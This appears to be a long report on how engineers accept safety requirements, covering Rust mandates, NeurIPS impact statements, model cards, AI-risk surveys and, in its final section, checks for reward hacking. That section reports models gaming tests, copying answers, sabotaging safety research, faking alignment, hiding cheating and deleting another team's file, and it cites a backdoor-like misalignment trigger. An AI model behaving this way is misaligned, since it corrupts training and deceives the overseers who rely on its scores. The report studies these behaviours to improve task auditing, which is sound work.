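The clearest sign of backlash comes from John Paul Adrian Glaubitz, a Debian developer who had worked on bringing Rust to more processors. Machine Herald's *Debian's APT Reaches Its 'No Earlier Than May 2026' Rust Window* (2026), an AI-written article, relays an LWN report that he criticised how Klode had communicated and said he was starting to regret the time he had given to Rust. This was one remark made during an argument, but the plan needed his help.

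Linuxiac's *APT 3.3.9 Package Manager Updates Cryptographic Policies* (2026), published on 4 December, describes a new version of APT for Debian's development branch. It lists no Rust code among the changes, though earlier versions may have added some. If APT still had no Rust code seven months after the earliest date for adding it, Klode could have given the volunteers more time without delaying anything.

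### Ubuntu's rewrite of its core utilities

Canonical announced its plan on 12 March 2025. According to the Russian news item *Ubuntu 26.10 полностью переводит Coreutils на Rust и лицензию MIT после аудита* (2026), the company presented the change as long-term modernisation and didn't call the GNU versions outdated or unsafe. It made the Rust versions the default in Ubuntu 25.10, a short-lived release, to test them before the 2026 release, which it supports for years.

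Canonical commissioned the outside audit because an internal review had raised serious concerns. Because of the timing flaws, Canonical kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` (the commands for copying, moving and deleting) in the long-term release, Ubuntu 26.04. The developers then fixed the Rust versions, and in September 2026 *Ubuntu's Rustification Has a New Milestone! Coreutils Migration is Complete* (Rudra, 2026) reported that Ubuntu 26.10 would use them for these last three commands too.

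Critics also objected to how Canonical reported the flaws. In *uutils coreutils CVEs*, Funk (2026) complained that Canonical had announced that most issues were resolved without saying which remained. He found three unresolved issues in a fully updated copy of Ubuntu 26.04. Funk works on GNU coreutils and acknowledged that he might be overestimating the danger.

On Ubuntu's forum, one user counted 523 entries in the Rust utilities' package list and asked whether anyone had audited the outside code. An Ubuntu developer described a new way to record which packages a program contains, so people can check them for known flaws, but conceded that it wouldn't detect new ones. The concern is reasonable, since a malicious change to one of those packages could do harm without any memory error.

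Another user asked why Ubuntu's standard set of programming tools required the Rust utilities. Klode, who also works on Ubuntu, had explained in a note that the requirement was a temporary hack. Users can switch to the GNU versions after installation, but the developer who answered questions about this didn't know whether the option would last.

In *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils*, Holwerda (2026) is a little hesitant about replacing such well-tested tools. The model of ageing code supports him, because a rewrite of decades-old programs gives up many years of fixes. But memory errors still turn up in the old code. Ubuntu's *USN-8697-1* describes one that affected Ubuntu 26.04, in the GNU version of `uniq`, a command that removes repeated lines.

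Canonical imposed more change on more people than Debian did, but it also did most of the work itself and let them switch back. When the audit went badly, it held back the three riskiest commands instead of sticking to its schedule.

### When the Pentagon required Ada

The US government has already tried requiring a programming language by law. The Defense Department had commissioned Ada to replace the many languages its contractors used. Ada checks for errors such as reading past the end of an array. Congress ordered the department to write all its software in Ada from June 1991 where this was cost-effective, unless an official granted an exemption.

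Supporters argued that Ada's strict checks would save money overall on software that the armed forces maintain for decades. Critics objected that commercial developers were choosing C and C++, which had more tools, ready-made code and available programmers. In the 1996 report *Ada and Beyond*, the National Research Council, which advises the US government, recommended keeping the Ada requirement only for some military systems. The Defense Department dropped it entirely in 1997.

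Rust has wider commercial support than Ada had, so the same law might work better today. But a legal requirement is slow to change if a better method appears. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, requires makers of digital products to sell them without known exploitable flaws but doesn't specify a programming language. A company that writes careful C++ can comply, and Stroustrup's objections would have little force against such a rule.

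### Why engineers hold back

For *Benefits and Drawbacks of Adopting a Secure Programming Language* (2021), Fulton, Chan and colleagues interviewed 16 mostly senior developers who had used Rust in their teams or tried to introduce it, and surveyed 178 members of the Rust community. The participants liked Rust's tools and documentation, and some thought Rust had improved their programming in other languages. The main drawbacks were the steep learning curve, missing libraries and doubts about hiring enough Rust programmers later. Because the participants were already interested in Rust, the study probably understates how much these problems discourage other developers.

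Google's experience suggests that developers can learn Rust within months. In its 2022 survey of more than 1,000 developers who had used Rust at work, over two-thirds said they felt confident contributing to a Rust program within two months. About half said that within four months they were as productive in Rust as in other languages. Few employers can offer as much training and help from experienced colleagues as Google, so developers at a small company will probably progress more slowly.

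Developers of embedded systems, the small computers inside products such as cars and medical devices, have further reasons to wait. *Rust for Embedded Systems* (Sharma et al., 2024) surveyed 225 developers and examined existing Rust software for these systems. It found that there was too little of this software and that connecting it to existing C code was difficult. A manufacturer may also use a processor whose maker supplies only a C compiler, and would then need new hardware to comply with a rule requiring Rust.

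### What AI agents changed in 2026

By 2026 AI agents had made large rewrites much cheaper. Bun's port to Rust, for example, took 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work and said the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

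These projects largely remove the objection that moving a large program is too expensive. They also weaken the objections about learning and hiring, since a programmer can ask an agent to write Rust that she could not yet write herself. She still has to understand the result well enough to be responsible for it, which takes longer if she is new to the language.

Easier translation doesn't help much with the kind of flaw that Zellic found. An agent can reproduce behaviour that is clear from the code and its tests, but someone's script may rely on an odd detail that no test covers. Agents might help volunteers bring Rust to an old processor, but people would still have to test the compiler on the machine and maintain it afterwards. A maintainer who wants to keep a program in one language will still object, however easy the translation is.

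AI also gives C programmers an alternative to switching languages, because it can find memory errors in existing code. In the model above, if people found and fixed 60% of the remaining flaws each year instead of 30%, the number of flaws would settle at 167 instead of 333. But they would still have to fix 100 flaws every year, and overworked maintainers are already struggling with the flaws AI finds. Writing new code in Rust reduces that work over time.

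### When engineers are likely to accept a requirement

The following conditions are an inference from these few cases, since nobody has compared similar teams under different rules.

Engineers will probably accept a requirement more easily if it starts with new code, because the benefits come quickly and nobody has to give up a program that works. Android's figures mainly support the technical part of this argument, since they don't measure how its programmers felt.

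People who require a memory-safe language should also do or fund the work that the requirement creates. The Linux kernel's Rust developers promised to repair their own code, and Canonical paid for an audit, but Debian's volunteers received a deadline. If a volunteer can't comply because no compiler exists for her processor, the advocates could offer to help build one or to keep an older version of the software available for a stated period.

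Affected engineers also accept a requirement more easily if they hear about it while they can still change it. Klode's conversation with a colleague who shared his opinion didn't give them that chance. With one email in July 2025, he could have asked the port volunteers how long they needed, and they might have told him about obstacles he didn't know of.

Finally, the rule should allow exceptions for stated reasons, such as missing hardware support or old code that programmers rarely change. The rule becomes a formality if officials grant exceptions too freely, but if they grant none, engineers with good reasons to refuse will oppose it alongside those who simply dislike being told what to do.

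## How machine-learning researchers have received safety and ethics requirements

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring every submitted paper to include a section on its broader impact, "including possible societal consequences – both positive and negative". The section did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it was not applicable if their paper was very theoretical. Most authors complied, but many put little into the section, even though it was easy to write, applied only to new work and allowed exceptions. The organisers dropped the requirement after a year.

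### What authors made of the impact statement

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. About three-quarters had submitted a paper, and the vast majority of those had spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another called the statement a burden on "already overworked researchers". Some respondents, though, valued having to think about the effects of their work.

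Two hours is very little next to the months that go into a paper, so the time alone can't explain the mockery. A better explanation may be that more than 75% of the respondents who had submitted papers believed nobody took the statements into account, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. They had some reason to think so, since according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), reviewers had to check whether a statement was adequate, but the organisers would not reject a paper solely because of it. The 50 respondents were volunteers who saw the survey on mailing lists and social media, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

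The statements also provide evidence about authors who never joined the argument. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 from the accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of authors effectively opted out, though the figure could be anywhere from 7% to 11% depending on how one reads some ambiguous statements. The differences between subjects were much larger.

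| Main subject of the paper | Authors who opted out | Average length in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

Authors wrote more when they could see how someone might use their work. A mathematician who proves that a training method converges has little to say about society that would not apply to every other paper in her field. Her refusal to write looks more like a reasoned choice than hostility to ethics. Three-quarters of the theory authors still wrote something, although the rules exempted them.

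Authors also preferred to write about benefits. Words meaning "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is crude, since an author can promise to help doctors without using any such word. But Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), and also noticed that some authors left out harmful effects or denied there were any.

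The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the researchers who wrote the paper had worked mainly on those questions. OpenAI had given the extra work to people with the time and knowledge to do it, and few university groups could do the same.

NeurIPS also introduced a separate ethics review in 2020. Reviewers could flag papers, and the organisers sent the technically strong ones to ethics advisers. Of the 13 papers sent, the organisers rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. Authors had submitted more than 9,000 papers, so if each impact statement took an hour, the statements took over 9,000 hours, or about 820 for every paper rejected or changed. Some reviewers may have flagged a paper because of its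 statement, and the calculation leaves out authors who privately changed their plans. Even so, the ethics review led to action on the few papers it concerned without adding work for most authors, whereas the statements took everyone's time and usually had no consequences.

### The move to a checklist

In 2021 the new organisers looked at a survey of authors, talked with researchers and replaced the separate section with a checklist. They said authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. One question was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could now put that discussion anywhere in the paper.

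The new question was clearer because it concerned only harm, so authors could no longer answer it with a list of benefits. But the discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page to make up for this and other new requirements, and authors could use it for anything, so writing about possible misuse still left them less room for their results.

Ashurst and colleagues mention "some degree of backlash" on social media and think it may have contributed to the change. The survey answers mostly express indifference, though. An author who writes two careless sentences is complying on paper rather than joining a backlash, much like a programmer who writes tests that check nothing. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that the organisers could have explained the purpose better and given authors a reason to do the task well. They also caution that one year, with little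 guidance and few examples to copy, was too short to judge what impact statements could achieve.

### What developers leave out of model cards

A model card is a short standard description that a developer publishes with an AI model. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of October 2022. Only 43% had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They then used a program to search the 32,111 cards for keywords to see which of the usual sections developers had filled in.

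| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation (how well the model did in tests) | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Suppose a developer publishes a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. She can write the training section of its documentation from her own notes in a few minutes. To write the limitations section, she might have to find out whether the model works on children, which means obtaining more X-rays and running new tests, and the result could put people off her model. Users need the limitations section more, but Hugging Face's own research had already found that developers considered it one of the two hardest to write.

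Developers hardly ever wrote the environmental section themselves. Of the 639 model cards that had one, 542 contained text that a model-building tool had inserted automatically. Without those, the share of cards with the section would have been 0.3% instead of 2.0%. Safer defaults in secure coding have the same advantage of not relying on developers to act. A tool can estimate the carbon emissions from training, but it can't find out by itself that an X-ray model fails on children.

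Liang and colleagues also tested whether model cards benefit the people who write them. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a poor card or none, taking 40 minutes per card on average. The researchers compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models. The new cards made no clear difference in the first batch, of 26 models, possibly because of Thanksgiving. In the second batch, of 16, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%). Advocates could tell developers that a card may bring more users, but they shouldn't promise it.

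The pattern seems to have lasted. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that over 90% covered the model's design, test scores and computing requirements. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why the model gives a particular answer. About 60% mentioned uses that the developer advised against. That looks better than the older figures on limitations, but the two studies used different methods to choose and score cards.

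### The people who promote responsible AI inside companies

Some companies have given employees the job of preventing unfair or harmful results from AI, usually under the name "responsible AI". For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who did this work at 19 organisations. Eleven did it in addition to their official jobs, and fourteen worked on it alone. One said that many volunteers struggled to get credit for the work in their performance reviews. Several organisations created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

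Many interviewees said colleagues could treat responsible AI as a "taboo topic". When interviewees raised a problem, people asked whose job it was. Some got attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out. Managers did respond to threats to the company's reputation, but this gave interviewees the most influence over the problems that would look worst in a newspaper.

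*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom worked on AI ethics or related questions. The interviewees described their colleagues as mostly friendly. A former employee of a large technology company recalled that nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but that teams felt "pressure to get this thing out". Product managers controlled the time and money and had launch dates to meet. If an ethics reviewer found a problem after the engineers had trained the model, fixing it could delay the launch. One interviewee thought most of the anger would disappear if teams consulted the reviewers at the start.

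Company targets made this worse. Managers judged teams on figures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had to prove that a safeguard would not lower those figures. An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention had to look for evidence that the company would lose more by leaving harmful content alone than by slowing its spread. He never saw anyone find such evidence. When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

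Frequent reorganisations also hurt people who depended on persuasion. The same intern had three bosses in three months. A colleague who has spent a year persuading a product manager has to start over when the company moves that manager to another team.

Some advocates suffered personally for their work. Rakova and colleagues reported that a few interviewees described stress connected with the work, and some had left their organisations by the time the paper was ready. One man told Ali and colleagues that he had quit because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have no protection if he reported it. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

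Both studies rely mainly on what advocates said about their colleagues, who might have described the same meetings differently. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined to take part, often because of confidentiality agreements. The researchers also put a simple question to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and five of them had not heard of a responsible AI team at their own company, which points more to ignorance than to resistance.

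Most of this resembles the experience of security champions whose managers appointed them and then gave them no time. It gives little support to the idea that moral accusation causes the resistance, because these advocates took great care not to accuse anyone. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" with engineers whenever she could and offered instead to help them make a better product. She found that everyone could support that goal, but product managers who agree with her still have launch deadlines to meet.

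A few companies had made the process formal. Teams had to assess a product's possible effects at the start, and a committee reviewed any use classed as sensitive. Interviewees at those companies usually liked this arrangement. Other interviewees wanted their companies to require ethics checks, as they already did for security and privacy. This was partly because, without a requirement, each of them had to persuade people alone.

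### What researchers say they worry about

Broader impact statements and fairness reviews mostly deal with harms AI already causes. Some safety advocates worry more that future AI could kill everyone or take permanent control. Surveys of researchers' views on this subject appear to contradict each other.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It included several differently worded questions about extinction, one of which asked how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered that question gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. The average is higher because a minority gave very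 high estimates.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of those who answered named extinction or a similar catastrophe. Far more named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) or misinformation (8.8%). In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI preprints, and they analysed 4,260 replies. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3% finished it.

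The two results are compatible. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which she sees every day. The 3.4% would also rise to 12% at most if it included everyone who mentioned alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient AI, human disempowerment, or safety in general. So the second survey is good evidence that few researchers in 2024 worried most about catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the rest dismissed it.

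Who answers a survey question affects the result at least as much as the wording does. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the 5% question before the discussion began, and the average answer was 50.5%. People who come to such an event have usually thought about the danger already. People who ignore a survey on AI may also differ from those who answer it, and 95% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues contacted did not finish their survey.

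*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. This could mean that explaining the arguments would win people over, but it could equally mean that people who find the idea absurd never read about it.

For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers about AI that does AI research and might improve itself faster and faster. The interviewees disagreed about whether this would happen and how dangerous it would be. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that fourteen of them ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk. Many doubted that anyone could draw a useful red line. One said that the more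 concrete a line becomes, the less it relates to the risk people are worried about.

Ethics staff had the same difficulty with fairness scores. Engineers ask for a numerical target they can meet, but a target precise enough to check may no longer measure what the advocate cares about.

Experts give much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median among forecasters with a strong record was 70%. An advocate who wants engineers to test a model before release could cite the risk of a disaster this size without having to convince them that humanity might die out.

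### The dispute over the extinction question

Some researchers object to being asked about extinction from AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a dispute over the survey by Grace and colleagues, which the research group AI Impacts runs. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, declined to take part because he thought the questions came from an "AI-doomer" point of view. Other critics pointed to funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and suspected that the movement had influenced the questions. Some of its donors have paid for campaigns about extinction from AI.

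O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that asking researchers for a probability assumes they have special knowledge of the future, reduces their uncertainty to a single number that hides it, and leaves no room for someone who would describe the risks in other terms.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. She said that at least one survey should ask, and that this need not crowd out other worries because they "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". She also defends the survey's method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She thinks people underrate it because of misunderstandings, and accepts that her group's brief description of the 2022 survey may have contributed to them.

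Grace is right that nobody can learn what researchers think about extinction without asking them. The critics' strongest point is that if people who dislike the framing refuse to take part, as Dietterich did, the remaining sample will be more worried than the profession as a whole. However, a survey about responsibility and present harms could be skewed the other way for the same reason. O'Donovan and colleagues also have a position to defend, since they think public debate gives too much attention to extinction.

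The two sides were arguing about the extinction estimate, not about a safety practice. A researcher can refuse to guess the probability of extinction and still test her models thoroughly. An advocate who cites the 5% figure to justify a test needlessly brings this argument into the discussion.

### Calls to slow the work in 2026

By 2026 many of the people calling for restraint were building the models themselves. In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). *AI researchers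 sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced models.

The signatories are a small part of the four companies' staff, and signing a letter takes less effort than filling in a limitations section. They also asked for a power that the government might use later, which did not require them to change their own work. Still, the letter makes it hard to claim that only outsiders want AI development to slow down.

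The debate has therefore moved towards what form a slowdown should take. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a government department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders argued that the industry's leaders admit they can't control what they are building. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, opposed the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants an agency to regulate AI, but he objects to a ban that is permanent and unilateral.

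Distrust of the people warning about AI does not always extend to their warnings. The same month, the heads of major AI companies called for a pause. *Statement* (2026), from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, argues that nobody should trust these "self-interested billionaires" but that people should believe them about the danger.

### Practices, predictions or people

Researchers seldom reject the practices in principle. Two-thirds of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. Yet more than 80% of model cards had no limitations section, and product teams that welcomed ethics staff often ran out of time to work with them. These findings cover different groups in different years, so they don't establish that the same researchers agreed and then failed to act. But the pattern is what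 one would expect if effort and incentives were the main obstacle.

Predictions of catastrophe divide researchers much more, partly according to how capable they expect AI to become. In 2024, 51% of the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things a person can, was inevitable. About 5% of this group named extinction or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who thought it inevitable and 10% of those who disagreed. Researchers who consider the technology overrated may see warnings about superintelligence as further exaggeration.

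There is much less evidence about hostility to the advocates themselves. The published surveys contain little about what researchers think of them, so the evidence consists of individual cases such as Dietterich's refusal and the suspicions about effective altruism. As with Rust, the people who feel insulted are also the most likely to speak up.

### How machine learning differs from software safety

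In both software security and machine learning, much of the harm falls on outsiders. A programmer who skips a security check puts her customers at risk, but they will probably notice if someone steals their money, and they can switch companies. A job applicant whom a hiring model wrongly rejects may never learn that the employer used one, so she can't complain, and the engineers get no sign that anything went wrong.

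Failures in machine learning are harder to count than memory flaws. Engineers mostly agree on what a memory flaw is, so Google could compare the number per million lines of Rust and C++. Advocates for impact statements have no comparable figure, because engineers disagree about how large a difference in accuracy between men and women makes a model unfair, and nobody can compile statistics on human extinction.

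The value of many practices is also less certain. Researchers still disagree about test-driven development, but they can test it by giving developers a task and counting the faults in the result. The best experiment on model cards measured downloads, so it tested whether a card attracts users but not whether it prevents harm. Checks for specific faults, such as reward hacking, should be easier to evaluate because an engineer can look at a case and decide whether the fault is present.

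The largest difference is that some advocates want the work itself to slow down or stop. A Rust developer in the Linux kernel wants a driver written a particular way, while someone who supports a pause doesn't want certain models built yet. Advocates can't settle that disagreement by doing the extra work for the engineer, because the engineer wants to build the model. Participants in a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues made a smaller demand of the same kind, recommending that employees and committees be able to veto an AI system without anyone overruling them.

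The benefit of slowing down also depends on what competitors do. A team that writes more tests benefits even if its rivals write none, but a company that delays a model by six months may lose its customers to one that doesn't, in which case the public is no safer. Engineers can therefore sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to start one alone. This may be why the employees addressed their letter to the government, and it partly supports Marcus's complaint about a ban in a single country.

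Advocates who only want a model tested or described have much more in common with their counterparts in software. Both depend on volunteers whose managers don't reward the work, and both get better results from a tool that fills in a section of the documentation than from a reminder to write it. An ethics review that begins after the engineers have trained the model comes too late, as Facebook's overnight lists of warnings did, and moving it to the design stage doesn't require changing anyone's opinion about AI.

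## Introducing checks for reward hacking to a training team

A training team can fix a flawed task most easily before training starts, when the task is still just a few files. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If a bug-fixing task lets the model edit the tests, the model can score as well by editing them as by fixing the bug, and training then makes it more likely to edit tests in future.

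Other flaws are harder to spot. A model may be able to end the program before any test runs, or find the correct fix in the project's version history. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a large training run, found the second flaw in SWE-Gym, a public set of coding tasks. Sometimes there are too few tests, so a model that makes an honest attempt gets full marks for wrong code.

To check for such flaws, a team can have an AI "hack agent" try to pass each task without solving it. Engineers then review what it finds and repair or drop the flawed tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes repeating the search after each round of repairs until the hack agent found nothing more. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes cleaning tasks beforehand and also excluding confirmed cheating attempts from training. An advocate can therefore present the check as ordinary engineering that other teams have tried.

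### Anthropic's study and the attempts to repeat it

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can also start misbehaving elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the design. The Anthropic researchers told a model about certain ways to cheat, using either hints in its instructions or invented documents such as blog posts. They then trained it on coding tasks where these tricks succeeded, taken from Anthropic's own training work, and ran six evaluations unrelated to those tasks.

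The models that had learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that ordinary training on human ratings removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed, worked better. The model still learns to cheat, but not to disobey. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why this works.

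Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four openly available models. Most learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the four worst runs with hints, the average rate of misbehaviour across the evaluations ranged from 4.0% to 6.4%. In four runs where the models had learned the tricks from documents, it ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. In one evaluation, the model was a trading assistant that would gain influence if another human manager broke the rules, and one model invented such a violation in 65% of trials. The largest model hardly changed, and inoculation prompting had no clear benefit.

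Jose and Stastny (2026) got clearer results in *Shallow Beliefs*, where they trained Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. Models given an inoculation prompt stayed about as well behaved as models that never learned to cheat. So did models trained on repaired tasks, and this result matters most to an advocate of checking. When Jose and Stastny instead prepared the model with documents describing cheating as acceptable, it approved of cheating but behaved worse after training. Its combined misalignment scores ran from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

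In both replications the model could cheat on every task, so they don't show what happens when only 5% of tasks are flawed, which is closer to what a training team faces.

Remedies applied during training may also hide the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Models trained with inoculation prompts had similar triggers. These models learned from fixed examples, and the effect was weaker but still present in set-ups closer to reinforcement learning. This is a reason to remove flawed tasks before training even if a remedy is available.

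### How common the flaws are

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports exploitable flaws in many widely used tasks. In its tests, frontier models told to cheat succeeded on 22% of 1,860 tasks, and on 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a popular test of AI agents.

The share of tasks found to be hackable depends heavily on how good the hack agent is. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, found wrong fixes that passed the tests for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. Both could see part of the correct fix, which a model in training can't. Without that help, Sonnet 5.5 found such fixes for 32% of the tasks.

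Few of these possible exploits end up in training data. Rajan also used AI models to check 873 successful attempts from the data behind one open coding model, and classified 6.9% as wrong fixes that the tests had accepted. In a newer public collection, the same kind of check found 2.3% of 384 attempts to be wrong fixes, which Rajan considers a lower limit.

Cheating rates vary even more between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when the security company Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios five times, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All five models that the UK AI Security Institute tested cheated on its cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

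Even a 0.8% rate of cheating can matter during training, because the model makes so many attempts. Suppose it attempts a flawed task 64 times, with an independent 0.8% chance of succeeding by cheating each time. The chance that it succeeds by cheating at least once is 1 − 0.992⁶⁴, or about 40%. If it does, training rewards that attempt.

### How well the checks work

Hack agents raise false alarms. Three of the 14 tasks that Rajan's first audit marked as flawed were sound, because the "cheating" solution was the correct fix. Rajan found these cases by comparing each solution with the correct one and running both on the same inputs. AI judges were less reliable, and were wrong that a new test would block a particular cheat in 30 of the 61 cases that Rajan could settle by running the test. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) also found that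 AI detectors did much worse on cheats that depend on a task's meaning than on those visible in the form of the code.

A much simpler check may identify the worst tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) took 16 solutions per task from an untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. This count correlated at 0.80 with the amount of wrong code that the original tests later rewarded in training.

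Checking tasks beforehand can't catch everything. *BenchShield* (2026) found cheating in 314 of 456 agent runs, and the agents typically did some honest work first, so an inspection of the task at the start missed it. The *Avalon-M1* team inspected its tasks before training and still had to keep inspecting them throughout the run, making 305 fixes in all.

Asking the model not to cheat is easier than adding checks but does little. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that an instruction to produce valid solutions lowered the cheating rate by about six percentage points, from above 50%.

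An advocate can truthfully tell her team that its tasks probably contain flaws, that the check will find some of them, and that someone will still have to watch the training run. She can add that cheating in training has sometimes led to wider misbehaviour, and that repairing the tasks prevented this in one experiment. She shouldn't promise that the check will make the model safe.

### Who benefits

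Engineers will probably resist checks for reward hacking less than most safety practices, because a model that cheats is a worse product and gives its developers misleading scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that had copied published answers from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. An engineer who had used the original scores to choose between two versions of that model could easily have picked the worse one.

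Customers also notice cheating. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The advocate can also easily demonstrate a hack agent's finding by running the wrong solution and showing her colleagues that it gets a full score.

The benefit to the model's ability is less certain. Zhang trained small models on the same tasks, scoring some with the original tests and others with a much larger set. The original tests inflated the training score by 8.4 percentage points. But on new tasks, the models trained with the larger set scored only 0.2 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Weak tests may do more harm to larger models that cheat deliberately. Until someone shows that, an advocate should promise engineers more trustworthy scores without claiming that the model will be more capable.

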